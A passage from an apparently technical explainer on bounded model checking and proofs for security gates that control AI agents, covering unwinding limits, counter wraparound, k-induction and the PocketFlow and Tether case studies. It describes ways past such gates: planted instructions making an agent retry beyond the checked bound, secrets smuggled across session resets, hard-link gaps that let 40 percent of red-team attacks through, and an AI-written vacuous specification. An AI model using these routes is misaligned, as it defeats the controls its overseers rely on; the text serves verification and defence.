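CBMC's default for unwinding assertions has changed. In the 2003 manual, they were on unless the user disabled them. The current CProver manual describes them as an option that the user enables, but Debian's reference page, *cbmc*, lists them among the checks that CBMC applies by default from version 6.0. An old script or tutorial can therefore give a different result on a newer version.

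How ESBMC treats runs longer than the loop limit depends on its mode. If the user sets a fixed limit that is too low, an unwinding assertion fails, as an example in ESBMC's *Usage* shows. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* describes two other modes that raise the limit step by step, by default up to 50. The falsification mode only looks for bugs and drops the longer runs at each step. The incremental mode also drops them during the search, but then checks separately whether it has fully unrolled every loop.

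Kani tries to unroll every loop automatically, which may never finish. According to Kani's *Attributes*, setting a limit turns this off and applies the limit to all loops, with one unwinding assertion for each. In the page's example, a function that adds up a three-element list needs a limit of 4, one more than the number of iterations. At 3, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani marks the other 186 checks as undetermined. Kani then prints an error message with two options, raising the limit or disabling unwinding assertions. Disabling them removes the message, but the check still leaves out an iteration that the list needs.

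| Tool and setting | If a loop can run past its limit |
|---|---|
| CBMC 6.0 or later, default | An unwinding assertion fails |
| CBMC, unwinding assertions off | CBMC drops the longer runs |
| ESBMC, fixed limit | An unwinding assertion fails |
| ESBMC, falsification mode | ESBMC drops the longer runs and raises the limit |
| ESBMC, incremental mode | ESBMC raises the limit, and reports success only once it has fully unrolled every loop |
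| Kani, fixed limit | An unwinding assertion fails |

### The encoding, initial states, assumptions and property

The solver's answer applies to the formula, which may not match the deployed program. The formula may treat integers differently, as with the 8-bit counter, the harness may replace a function with a stub, or the developer may have since changed the code.

The initial states matter for gates that can resume a session. The harness for the example gate starts with d and h at 0. If the deployed gate reloads a saved counter after a crash, it may start from another value, and the check doesn't cover that session. CBMC has an option that gives global variables arbitrary starting values, but these can include unrealistic ones. The example gate could then start with d at 0 and h at 3, which violates P before the first call, even though a new session never starts that way.

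If the harness assumes that tool numbers are below 12, the result no longer applies once a developer adds a thirteenth tool. An assumption that excludes every run makes any property pass, so developers need to check separately for such vacuous results.

Finally, the result covers only the property the developer wrote down. P concerns only the refusal count and doesn't require the gate to recognize a forbidden call. A gate that treated a payment to a blocked account as clean would satisfy P as long as it counted its refusals correctly.

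### Reading the verdict

Only an UNSAT result supports the guarantee. UNKNOWN means the solver stopped without deciding whether a violation exists. Running out of time or memory also leaves the question open. Delmas and colleagues' attempt to check the greatest-common-divisor function timed out, so it provided no evidence about whether the function was correct. A script that records a pass whenever it finds no counterexample in the output would count such a timeout as a success.

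The checker may also be unable to translate part of the program. Kani reports a check as undetermined if the result depends on a feature it doesn't support, such as machine instructions written directly into the Rust code. Kani's *Verification results* lists three other verdicts: success, failure and unreachable. A check is unreachable if no run gets to the line containing it. Kani can still report overall success when some checks are unreachable, as it does in one sample summary where 41 of 786 checks are. A developer who gets such a result should find out whether the security property is among the unreachable checks.

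A failure can also be misread, because it may result from the limit and not from a bug in the code. ESBMC's documentation has a short program that counts an arbitrary unsigned integer down to zero, then asserts that it is zero. The assertion is true for every input, but with a limit of 3, ESBMC reports a violation in which the integer starts at 3,170,305. The violated property is the unwinding assertion, not the program's own assertion.

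### How to word a bounded claim

If a run of CBMC confirmed the hand calculation for the example gate, its developer could report the result like this:

Starting from d = 0 and h = 0, no sequence of at most 100 calls, each forbidden or clean, brings this version of the gate to a state where h is 3 and d is below 3. The check treats d as an 8-bit unsigned integer and assumes that calls arrive one at a time. With an unwinding limit of 101, all assertions passed, including the unwinding assertions. The check does not cover sessions longer than 100 calls.

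A shorter version, such as "Model checking proves that the gate locks after three refusals," leaves out the bound, so readers will assume the claim holds for sessions of any length. Adding "in sessions of up to 100 calls" corrects this.

An accurate summary of the result is "The model checker found no sequence of up to 100 calls that unlocks the gate after three refusals." The shorter summary "The model checker found no way past the gate" suggests that the check covered every kind of attack, but it covered only this one property and cannot detect a route that bypasses the gate.

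## Why does a clean result not cover longer sessions?

The hand calculation for the example gate found no violation within 100 calls, and the same reasoning works up to 255. At the 256th refusal, d returns to 0:

| Call | Verdict | d | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, forbidden | refused | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd, forbidden | refused | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd, forbidden | refused | 3 | 3 |
| 4th to 254th, any | refused | 4 to 254 | 3 |
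| 255th, any | refused | 255 | 3 |
| 256th, any | refused | 0 | 3 |
| 257th, clean | allowed | 0 | 3 |

P fails after the 256th call. The gate then allows the clean 257th call and any further clean calls until it has refused three more forbidden ones. A solver would correctly return UNSAT for every bound from 0 to 255, even though the gate is insecure, and would return SAT at 256.

One in eight of all possible sequences of 256 calls ends in the violation, although no sequence of 255 calls does. The proportion is this high because only the first three calls have to be forbidden; after that, the gate refuses every call. An agent that keeps retrying after the gate has locked it out would unlock the gate by accident.

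A wider counter delays the fault. At one refused call per second, an 8-bit counter wraps around in just over four minutes, a 16-bit counter in about 18 hours and a 32-bit counter in about 136 years. A developer might reasonably accept 136 years, but the justification would be this calculation, not the bounded check.

### The formula ends at call k

The formula for bound k contains no variable for any state after sk. Suppose a second version of the gate stops d at 255 instead of letting it wrap around, so the gate stays locked permanently. The two versions behave identically for the first 255 calls, so no check limited to those calls can distinguish the correct version from the faulty one.

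If a gate stores nothing between calls, a check of one arbitrary call covers every call. But most gates accumulate state, such as counters, quotas, approvals and records of what the agent has read, so a later call can differ from all the earlier ones. In the table, the 256th call is the first to reach the example gate when d is 255, so the gate's correct handling of the first 255 calls doesn't show that it will handle this one correctly.

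*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) reports failures of this kind in less contrived code. FCP checks AI-written software against the original request, and one of its test cases was a class that manages a gift card. For some versions of the class, the system could prove a requirement only for sequences of up to 10 calls. Four of these bounded results were false for longer sequences, with failures at calls 21, 41 and 4,155. The specification keeps its own record of the balance, much as h keeps a record for the example gate, and a long sequence pushed that record out of its declared range. Seven other bounded results, for a rate limiter, have no known failure, but nobody has proved them for longer sequences.

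### An attacker chooses how long to continue

A fault at the 256th refusal can matter even if few sessions normally get that far, because whoever controls the agent's calls also controls how many there are. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can tell the agent to keep trying. If the developer has published the bound, the attacker also knows how long a session must be to go beyond what was checked.

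In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) compared random faults with deliberate ones. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran each for a fixed number of steps. A program passed if it had not performed a forbidden operation by then. About 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 30 percent passed an 8-step test and 0.2 percent passed a 32-step test. Only two unsafe programs of any length passed a 64-step test, and none passed a 128-step test.

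Each program written to defeat a particular test computed the test's verdict on it and then did the reverse. For example, if a test watched the first half of the permitted time, the program waited until just after the halfway point. This strategy worked at every time limit tried, from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the test that ran for the full period always caught the program written to defeat it.

The random programs are tiny and don't represent real gates, so the percentages don't apply to real gates. But the experiment illustrates why a low failure rate under random testing is weak evidence that a gate is safe from someone who can choose the sequence.

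### How long agent sessions are

Published checks often use small bounds. The Alloy Analyzer, a tool for checking software designs, stops at 10 steps by default, according to *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026). Shashank's bounded results for the rate limiter cover 8 to 15 calls.

Many agent sessions are longer than this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median session contained 25 tool calls and the mean was 101. One session in ten had at least 176 calls, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. A bound of 10 calls would cover fewer than half of these sessions, and the example gate's bound of 100 would leave out more than a tenth. Between 1 and 10 percent of the sessions reached a 256th call, although the example gate would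 fail only if it had refused 256 calls.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger dataset, with 28.5 million tool calls on GitHub's platform for cloud agents, or about 46 for each session with a log. These sessions are shorter partly because GitHub starts a new session in a fresh environment for each follow-up request, while Zhu and colleagues count a whole conversation as one session. Individual runs can also be very long. One of the longest in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark that simulates a user working with a programming agent, took more than 1,000 steps.

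A developer choosing a bound needs to know how long the gate keeps its state. If the gate resets its counters for each conversation, the figures from Zhu and colleagues are a reasonable guide for a programming agent. If the gate keeps a quota for each customer account over several months, the relevant run includes every call from every conversation in those months.

### Why no tool can settle the question for every program

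A tool can in principle answer any question about a program's runs up to a fixed length, because there are only finitely many to examine. No general method can answer such questions about runs of every length for all programs.

A gate could run one step of another program at each call and let everything through once that program stops. Such a gate is secure if and only if the other program runs forever. A tool that could correctly tell whether every such gate is secure could therefore tell whether every program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

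Pérez-Acle applies the same construction to a related setting, in which an agent writes whole programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs it permits and another for programs it forbids. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Programs can run other programs inside themselves.
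- The rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour, such as its actions and answers.
- Each verdict comes with a finite certificate that a machine can check in finite time, although the certificate may be of any size and finding it may take forever.

Under these assumptions, no pair of rulebooks classifies every program correctly for any of the three rules in the paper. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", the number of steps before a violation serves as a certificate for it, but no sound system of certificates covers every safe program. The other two rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", are harder still, because no sound system covers all the compliant programs, and none covers all the violating ones.

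One of the paper's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. The program passed a bounded test of a million steps, but nobody can currently certify that it is safe.

The theorem rules out any method that reaches the right verdict on every program, but it still allows a proof that a particular gate is secure. In an exhaustive run of 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified 98 percent for the safety rule and made no mistakes.

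A time limit makes the problem decidable, but checking may still take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must take time roughly proportional to the limit on some programs. A bounded model checker can be much faster on many gates, but it will time out on others.

### Gates with finite memory

The example gate avoids undecidability because it has finitely many states. With 256 values of d and four of h, it has at most 1,024 states, and a program can check them all almost instantly. A gate that keeps the complete session history has no such limit, because its state grows with every call. FORGE's graph of messages, calls and results also grows this way unless the developer limits its size.

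Every real computer has finite memory, so a long enough search can in principle settle any safety question about it. A program with m bits of state has at most 2^m states, and a shortest violation never visits the same state twice. But a gate that stores 40 bytes could have about 2 × 10^96 states. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of state must sometimes take on the order of 2^m steps. Real gates often reach only a small fraction of their possible states, and methods such as induction can cover many states at once, so a particular gate may be far easier to check than the worst case.

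### Requirements about endless runs

This kind of search cannot check liveness properties at any bound, because no finite run violates them. Suppose a gate holds each large payment until a person approves or rejects it, and the requirement is that every held payment eventually gets an answer. A run in which a payment has waited 100 steps does not violate this requirement, because the answer may still come at step 101.

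One approach is to search, as the 1999 method does, for a run that loops back to an earlier state. If the gate drops a payment from its queue and then waits in an unchanging state, the checker finds a loop of one step. The developer has to add an assumption that the person eventually responds, or the checker will report a run in which the person never does. A clean result means that no violating loop fits within k steps. The search can also miss a gate whose stored data keeps growing, because such a gate may run forever without answering or returning to an earlier state.

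The other common approach is to set a deadline. "Every held payment gets an answer within 20 steps" is a safety property, and a run of 21 steps can violate it. In Shashank's tests of a payment function, a run that exceeds a fixed number of calls counts as unfinished, so the tool can report a violation of a rule such as "keep trying until it succeeds". The deadline may be wrong. One hardware specification in the same study required a response within 12 clock cycles, but the tool found that the shortest achievable limit was 17.

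### Requirements about pairs of runs

Checking confidentiality requires comparing runs. Suppose a gate refuses any payment above a customer's credit limit, which the agent is not supposed to learn. A refused $500 payment violates nothing on its own, but if the same calls would be approved for a customer with a higher limit, the verdict reveals something about the limit. An agent can then work out the limit by trying different amounts. The gate violates strict confidentiality by design, so the developer has to decide how much it may reveal.

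Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties because they apply to sets of runs rather than to each run separately. To check the simplest ones, a developer can put two copies of the gate into one harness, give them the same calls but different secrets, and assert that their outputs match. This technique, called self-composition, turns the comparison into an ordinary safety property of the combined program, so existing bounded model checkers can test it. The resulting formula is larger because it has to describe both runs.

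Other hyperproperties require that for every run there is another run that looks the same to an observer but contains a different secret. A plain SAT formula cannot express this directly, because a SAT solver only checks whether some solution exists. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) instead translates the problem into a quantified Boolean formula, which can combine "for every" with "there exists". *HyperQB* (Hsu, Bonakdarpour and Sánchez, 2021) presents a tool that can search either for a violation or for runs that demonstrate the property. The tool takes models written in the language of the model checker NuSMV, so a developer would first have to write a model of the gate.

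Stopping two runs at the same step can also cause false alarms. In Pérez-Acle's experiment, a bounded test wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of programs that did not leak their secret. At the longest limit, 4,096 steps, the test made 5,434 such errors. In these cases, the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one was always ahead when the test stopped. Raising the limit did not reduce these errors. Comparing the two copies of a gate after each call, instead of after a set number of machine steps, avoids the mismatch as long as both copies return a verdict.

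### The small-scope hypothesis

The usual defence of small bounds is the small-scope hypothesis, which is that most faults in a design show up in some small example. It is associated with Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy. If the hypothesis is true, checking every case with a few objects and a few steps finds most of the faults that a much larger search would find.

There is good evidence that limited searches miss few bugs. In Shashank's study, 1,535 results passed a search over a limited set of inputs. A later proof confirmed 1,517 of them for every input and found only 7 failures. The limited set often contained more than 100,000 calls, but the tool built it from boundary values in the request and mostly from short sequences. *The Decidability of Verification under Promising 2.0* (2020) looked for bugs in concurrent programs and limited the number of certain key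 events in each run. A limit of 10 or less was enough in most of its examples, and bugs that the researchers had inserted into two protocols needed limits of only 6 and 2.

The hypothesis can be proved for some programs. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) presents a method for proving that if a program fails at all, it fails on a small input. The method suits programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input. For other programs, according to the paper, verification theory offers little explanation of why the hypothesis should hold.

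The example gate shows what can go wrong when a program lacks this structure. Removing one refusal from the 256-call violation makes the violation disappear, so a shorter version of the session does not reveal the fault. The depth of the fault depends on the width of the counter, and quotas, timeouts and buffer sizes can create similar faults at whatever number the programmer chose. A developer who suspected the counter could check a version with a 3-bit counter, which would fail at the eighth call. But someone who had not thought of wraparound would have no reason to build that version, and might model d as an unlimited integer, which would remove the fault from the model.

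The evidence is also biased, because a search with small bounds finds only faults that small runs expose, and researchers who insert bugs may choose ones that are easy to trigger. More importantly, the hypothesis is only about most faults, and an attacker needs just one that the check missed. It is still a good reason to run a bounded check early and often.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) relies on the hypothesis in a design for controlling agents in regulated fields such as medicine. EHV compiles a policy into a grammar of permitted actions and prevents the language model from producing any text outside it. Sharma described the system in the specification language TLA+ and used its model checker, TLC, to look for a state in which an invalid action gets through. The search generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, and found no violation. The state graph had a depth of 8,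 so the TLA+ model can reach any of those states within a few steps.

The model has one agent, three possible actions and at most five versions of the policy, while the paper's medical example has 5,000 agent instances, each making 100 recommendations an hour. Sharma acknowledges that the model leaves out simultaneous actions by several agents, realistic conflicts between policy updates, and unlimited sequences of policy versions, and leaves a proof without these limits to future work. But the paper also claims that the check guarantees safe policy changes "across the entire concurrent lifecycle", which a model with one agent cannot support.

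The small-scope hypothesis would justify replacing 5,000 agents with two or three, but not with one, because a fault that depends on two agents acting at once cannot occur in a one-agent model, however long the run. Adding agents is also likely to increase checking time more than adding steps. In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, each increase in the maximum number of objects multiplied the checking time, by ten or more for some designs, while extra steps increased it much less.

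## What would turn a bounded result into a proof for every length?

A clean result at bound k becomes a proof for sessions of every length once something rules out longer counterexamples. Take the second version of the example gate, which stops its counter at 255. In the C code, it replaces d = d + 1 with:

```c
if (d < 255) d = d + 1;
```

A clean result through 255 calls is enough to prove P for sessions of every length for this corrected gate, but not for the faulty gate, whose counter wraps around. You can't tell from the solver's answer that the result for the corrected gate covers every length.

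### Completeness thresholds

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (2004), define a completeness threshold as any length such that if no run up to that length violates the requirement, no run of any length does. Every system with finitely many states has one.

For a safety property such as P, a bound is high enough if the gate can get from the start to every reachable state within that many calls. The lowest such bound is the reachability diameter, which is the fewest calls needed to get to the state farthest from the start.

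| | Faulty gate | Corrected gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 259 | 256 |
| Fewest calls to the last of them | 258 | 255 |
| Clean through 255 calls | yes | yes |
| Does that prove P for every length? | no | yes |

The corrected gate has one reachable state for each value of d, because h is always the smaller of d and 3. It has visited all of them after 255 refusals. The faulty gate has three more reachable states, in which h is 3 and d is 0, 1 or 2. It first reaches them after 256, 257 and 258 refusals, and they are the only states that violate P.

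Liveness properties need a different threshold. Kroening and Strichman (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters*, showed that the threshold for simple liveness properties is the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice.

### Why thresholds are hard to find

The lowest threshold is 0 if the gate satisfies its requirement, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample. Knowing this number would let someone determine almost immediately whether the gate satisfies its requirement, so Clarke and colleagues conclude that finding it is at least as hard as checking the gate. They instead look for numbers that are certain to be no lower than the threshold, such as the diameter.

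The diameter is often hard to find too. To confirm that it is at most k, one has to show that every state reachable in k + 1 steps is also reachable in at most k. As with some of the hyperproperties described earlier, a plain SAT formula cannot express this directly. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods essentially compute the set of all reachable states. But a developer who has that set can check it for violations directly and no longer needs the bounded check.

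Biere and colleagues proposed the recurrence diameter as a substitute. It is never lower than the diameter, so it is a safe bound for P. A SAT solver can find it using a formula that describes a path of k steps from the start and requires all its states to be different. For the corrected gate, this formula is SAT through k = 255 and UNSAT at 256, which shows that a check through 255 calls is complete. For the faulty gate, it stays SAT through k = 258.

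Requiring all states to differ makes the formula large. A path of 256 steps has 257 states, which form 32,896 pairs to compare. Kroening and Strichman made the formula smaller by having it sort the states first and then compare only neighbours.

The recurrence diameter can also be far higher than necessary. Suppose a gate stores ten approvals, and the user can switch one on or off at each step. Any combination is at most ten steps from the start, so the diameter is 10. But a path can visit all 1,024 combinations without repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is 1,023. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that the gap can be exponential, and that computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even with a complete map of the states and transitions. Computing it is harder still when the system is described compactly, for example as a program.

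Counters are a common source of trouble. Clarke and colleagues name them as the leading cause of extremely long loop-free paths in hardware. Widening the corrected gate's counter to 32 bits would raise its diameter to about 4.3 billion, although the gate's behaviour would stay the same. (Since the gate only needs to know whether d is 0, 1, 2 or more, a developer could replace the counter with one that has four values.)

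Systems without counters can have very low diameters. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of hardware components in which about a quarter had a diameter below 20. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters from 1 to 8 for a group of fault-tolerant distributed algorithms. An SMT solver found each diameter by testing one candidate after another, and the resulting bounded checks were complete for any number of participants. The search ended for all of the survey's benchmarks, but it may never end for other systems of this kind.

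### k-induction

Induction can prove a property P without reaching every state. The base case is that P holds at the start. The step case is that if P holds before a call, it also holds afterward. Together they cover sessions of every length, and the step case requires only one copy of the gate in the formula.

The step case can fail because it can begin in any state that satisfies P, including states that no session reaches. For the corrected gate, the solver can choose d = 0 and h = 2, which satisfies P because P only restricts states in which h is 3. A forbidden call then brings the gate to d = 1 and h = 3, which violates P. In a real session d is 2 whenever h is 2, but P doesn't include that condition.

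*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes k-induction, a stronger form of induction. The base case checks that P holds in the first k states of every session. The step case checks that any k consecutive states satisfying P are followed by another state that satisfies P. A higher k often helps because an unreachable state can then break the step case only if a longer run of states satisfying P leads to it, and there may be no such run.

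For the corrected gate, the step case fails for every k. While d is below 3, the gate allows clean calls and changes nothing, so the solver can start at d = 0 and h = 2, make enough clean calls to fill the history, and then make a forbidden call.

Sheeran and colleagues solve this problem by requiring all the states in the step case to be different. This doesn't hide any real violation, because a shortest counterexample never repeats a state. The longest histories that now end in a violation are:

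| History | Violation |
|---|---|
| d = 0, h = 2 | d = 1, h = 3 |
| d = 0, h = 1, then d = 1, h = 2 | d = 2, h = 3 |

Neither history can start any earlier. A refusal always leaves d at 1 or more, so the only call that leads to a state with d = 0 is a clean call in that same state. So no history has three different states, and the step case succeeds at k = 3. The base case then needs only the first three states, or sessions of up to two calls. These two small checks prove P for every length, whereas the bounded proof needs 255 copies of the gate.

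On the faulty gate, the step case fails at every k up to 256. At k = 257, the base case includes the state after the 256th call and finds the real violation. A failed step case alone doesn't show that a gate is faulty, since the step case also fails on the corrected gate at k = 1 and k = 2.

Sheeran and colleagues used the method on circuit designs at Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, and most of their examples needed only a low k. They expected some systems to be too deep for it, partly because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the path length. In *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (2005), an extended version of the 2004 paper, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues point out that k may have to be as high as the completeness threshold in the worst case.

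Whether a developer can use k-induction depends on the checker. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC, CPAchecker and 2LS offer it. CBMC and Kani don't.

### Stronger invariants

A developer can also make induction work by proving more than P. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For the corrected gate, one such condition is:

```
h = min(d, 3)
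```

The condition h = min(d, 3) holds at the start, when both variables are 0. An allowed call changes neither variable. If the gate refuses a call when d is 0, 1 or 2, h equals d and both rise by one. If it refuses a call when d is 3 or more, h stays at 3 and d stays at 3 or more. The condition implies P, because min(d, 3) can be 3 only if d is at least 3. It also excludes the troublesome state d = 0, h = 2, so the proof needs only one step.

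An ordinary bounded model checker can check this step, even if it has no k-induction mode:

```c
int main(void) {
    d = nondet_uint8();
    h = nondet_uint8();
    assume(h == (d < 3 ? d : 3));   /* any state that fits   */
    gate(nondet_bool());            /* one arbitrary call    */
    assert(h == (d < 3 ? d : 3));   /* the next state fits   */
}
```

The harness makes a single call, but it starts from every state that satisfies the invariant, so the result applies to every call in every session. The developer also has to check that the starting state satisfies the invariant and that the invariant implies P.

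For the faulty gate, the assertion fails only when a call arrives while d is 255 and h is 3. A bounded search from the start of the session needs 256 calls to expose the same fault. The one-call check is useful even to a developer who only wants to find bugs, although someone then has to work out whether a session can reach the failing state.

A proof for every length still depends on the encoding. If d were encoded as a mathematical integer, the one-call check would also pass for the faulty gate.

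### Finding invariants automatically

Someone has to find the invariant, which is easy for a gate with two variables and difficult for one with fifty. When an induction attempt fails, the failing state is often a good clue. Here, the state d = 0, h = 2 suggests that the proof needs a statement linking d and h. Several methods automate the search for an invariant.

**Interpolation**, which Kenneth McMillan adapted to model checking, extracts an invariant from a failed search for counterexamples. Suppose the solver returns UNSAT for runs of three calls. The tool splits the formula into two parts, one with the initial state and the first call, and the other with the later calls and the violation. It then uses the solver's refutation to compute an interpolant, a condition on the state between the two parts. Every state the gate can reach with its first call satisfies the interpolant, and no state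 that satisfies it can lead to a violation within the remaining two calls.

For the corrected gate, the interpolant might be h ≤ d. The tool adds all the states that satisfy it to the set of starting states and repeats the check. If an interpolant adds no new states, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant, and P holds for every length. In this case the tool can stop early, because every call preserves h ≤ d. A different interpolant might include an unreachable state from which a few calls lead to a violation. The tool then raises the bound and starts again, since the violation may not be real.

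**IC3**, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, avoids long formulas altogether. It finds a state that is one step away from a violation, then tries to show that no session reaches that state, working backward one step at a time. Whenever it succeeds, it records a general reason that excludes many similar states. On the corrected gate, an idealised run could produce these facts:

- If d is 0, then h is 0.
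- If d is at most 1, then h is at most 1.

The first fact excludes the states d = 0, h = 1 and d = 0, h = 2. The second excludes d = 1, h = 2. Together with P, they imply that h never exceeds d, which is the same invariant as before. On the faulty gate, IC3 would work backward from the wraparound through 255 earlier refusals to the initial state, producing a real counterexample.

Both methods will find a proof or a counterexample for a system with finitely many states if they have enough time and memory, but they may run out of either when the only suitable invariants are very long. They may never finish if the gate's data can grow without limit. For example, they might rule out one value of a counter after another without finding the general rule. A gate like FORGE may also need an invariant that refers to every message in the session, and the basic versions of these methods cannot express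 one.

According to Clarke and colleagues, McMillan's methods may, in the worst case, not finish until they reach the completeness threshold, after more work than a plain bounded check to that depth. But they finished earlier in all of McMillan's experiments.

Language models can also suggest invariants, and Dantas and colleagues describe work that combines such models with ESBMC for this purpose. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the checker accepts an invariant only after confirming that every step preserves it.

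### Capping the session

A developer who can't find an invariant may be able to change the gate so that it ends every session after N calls and then resets all state. No run is then longer than N calls, so a clean result through N covers every run. With a cap of 100 calls, the earlier result for the faulty gate would be complete. The counter could still wrap around in principle, but no session would last long enough for that to happen.

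The argument has three premises, and each can fail.

**Nothing persists between sessions.** If the gate saves d to a database and reloads it, 256 refusals can accumulate over several sessions. Files outside the gate can also persist. An agent could copy a secret into a harmless-looking file just before the session ends. If the reset erases the gate's record of that copy but leaves the file, the agent can send the file out in the next session. A complete reset also cancels the lock. An agent that can start new sessions then gets three more refusals each time, so the property "locked after three refusals" limits refusals only within a single session.

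**Nothing runs in parallel.** With a cap of 100, two calls that arrive together may both read a count of 99 and both go ahead, which makes 101 calls. Checking a little past the cap would cover this overrun, but not the lost refusals described earlier, because a harness that makes one call at a time never produces the runs in which refusals get lost.

**The cap works.** The code that counts calls can have the same faults as the code that counts refusals. If a developer sets a cap of 300 but stores the count in 8 bits, the count never reaches 300 and the cap never ends the session. The count must also include refused and failed calls, since they change the gate's state too.

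The developer can test the last premise with the same tool by having the harness make calls until the gate closes the session, rather than stopping after 100 calls. With an unwinding limit of 101, the unwinding assertion passes only if the gate always closes the session within that limit. If the cap is broken, the assertion fails however high the limit is set.

A cap also interrupts legitimate work. A cap of 100 calls would cut off more than a tenth of the programming sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. A cap of 1,500 would cut off fewer than one in a hundred, but the developer would need to run a bounded check of 1,500 calls, which may take too much computation for a gate of realistic size.

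### A proved limit on steps in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney (2026) proved in *Containment Verification* that a cap of this kind works for sessions of every length. They verified the main loop of PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the Dafny source, a procedure with no body takes the place of the AI, so the proof has to cover every action the procedure could return. The interface has four kinds of action.

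They proved that every file the loop reads is inside a designated workspace, every tool it calls is on a list of permitted tools, and the number of steps never exceeds the configured maximum. The proof shows that every step of a detailed model of the loop matches a step of a simpler model that follows the policy. It relies on an inductive invariant with several parts. One part relates the step count to the length of the recorded history, much as h = min(d, 3) relates the two counters in the example gate.

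Moon and Varshney automated most of the effort by using a series of prompts to two Claude models to produce the specification, the models and the proof. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then checked each path through the loop in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The four runs covered two small workflows, so it is unclear how the effort would grow for a framework with dozens of actions.

The guarantee depends on the policy being the right one, on Dafny's verifier and compiler, and on a small piece of unverified code that passes the AI's actions to the loop. It holds only if every outside effect goes through the loop. The model leaves out concurrency and timing. Dafny compiles the verified source into Python, and the guarantee applies to that generated program, so a developer who installs the ordinary version of PocketFlow doesn't get it.

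One run also produced an empty statement. The workflow read documents from a permitted list, but the policy template had no field for documents. A language model with access to the workflow's code left the template's list of tool calls empty. The statement that every tool call is permitted was then true only because the list was empty, and nothing checked which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three additional tests that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch weak specifications.

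Moon and Varshney stress that a narrower interface gives a stronger guarantee. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", a proof that the agent performs only permitted actions rules out very little.

### Tether's proofs about shell commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that do have a shell. Its gate runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into a short list of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The gate then checks these actions against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows them all, the gate makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

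In the main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate allows the first and refuses the second because the copy passed the label "sensitive" on to the report. The label follows the data through any number of further copies.

The policy they tested has 24 rules, and they proved seven invariants about it for every initial state and every sequence of abstract actions. One is that an agent starting without secret data never receives any. Part of the argument is a single inductive step. Only a read or a network reply can raise the label on what the agent knows, and the policy blocks both if the source's label is "secret". So if the agent's label is below "secret" before an action, it is still below "secret" afterward.

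The invariant also covers the data itself. This part is harder to prove because the labels could be wrong, so the proof follows where the data goes without relying on them. The check of the example gate needs h in addition to d for the same reason. Other invariants are that secret data never leaves the machine and that the agent can't gain higher privileges once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

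A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the language model. When a proof attempt fails, the language model can try to find a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant, and Lean checks whether it does. If both attempts fail, it remains unknown whether the invariant holds. The researchers developed the policy over repeated rounds in which a language model proposed rules, the researchers replayed recorded agent sessions against them, and Lean checked that the invariants still held.

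The proofs cover the same Lean code that checks the actions, so there is no separate model that could differ from the policy in use. The proofs still rely on Lean, the operating system, the recording of system calls, the disposable file system and the network proxy. They also rely on the translation into abstract actions, which Sistla and colleagues tested but did not prove correct.

Sistla and colleagues tested this translation by having an AI agent try to get past the gate in ten tasks. In the first round, 40 percent of the attacks succeeded, partly because the translation ignored hard links, which give the same file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. A proof about sequences of abstract actions, of any length, cannot reveal this kind of gap, because the missing action never appears in the sequences.

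On recorded sessions from two benchmarks, the gate blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7 percent of harmless sessions. These figures probably overstate its performance somewhat, because the researchers had used benchmark sessions to refine the policy. They also exclude sessions with background processes or database queries, whose effects the gate can't yet track. The gate can block such operations outright, which preserves the invariants but stops the agent from doing ordinary work that requires a background process or a query.

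## How is a solver check combined with a finite-state search?

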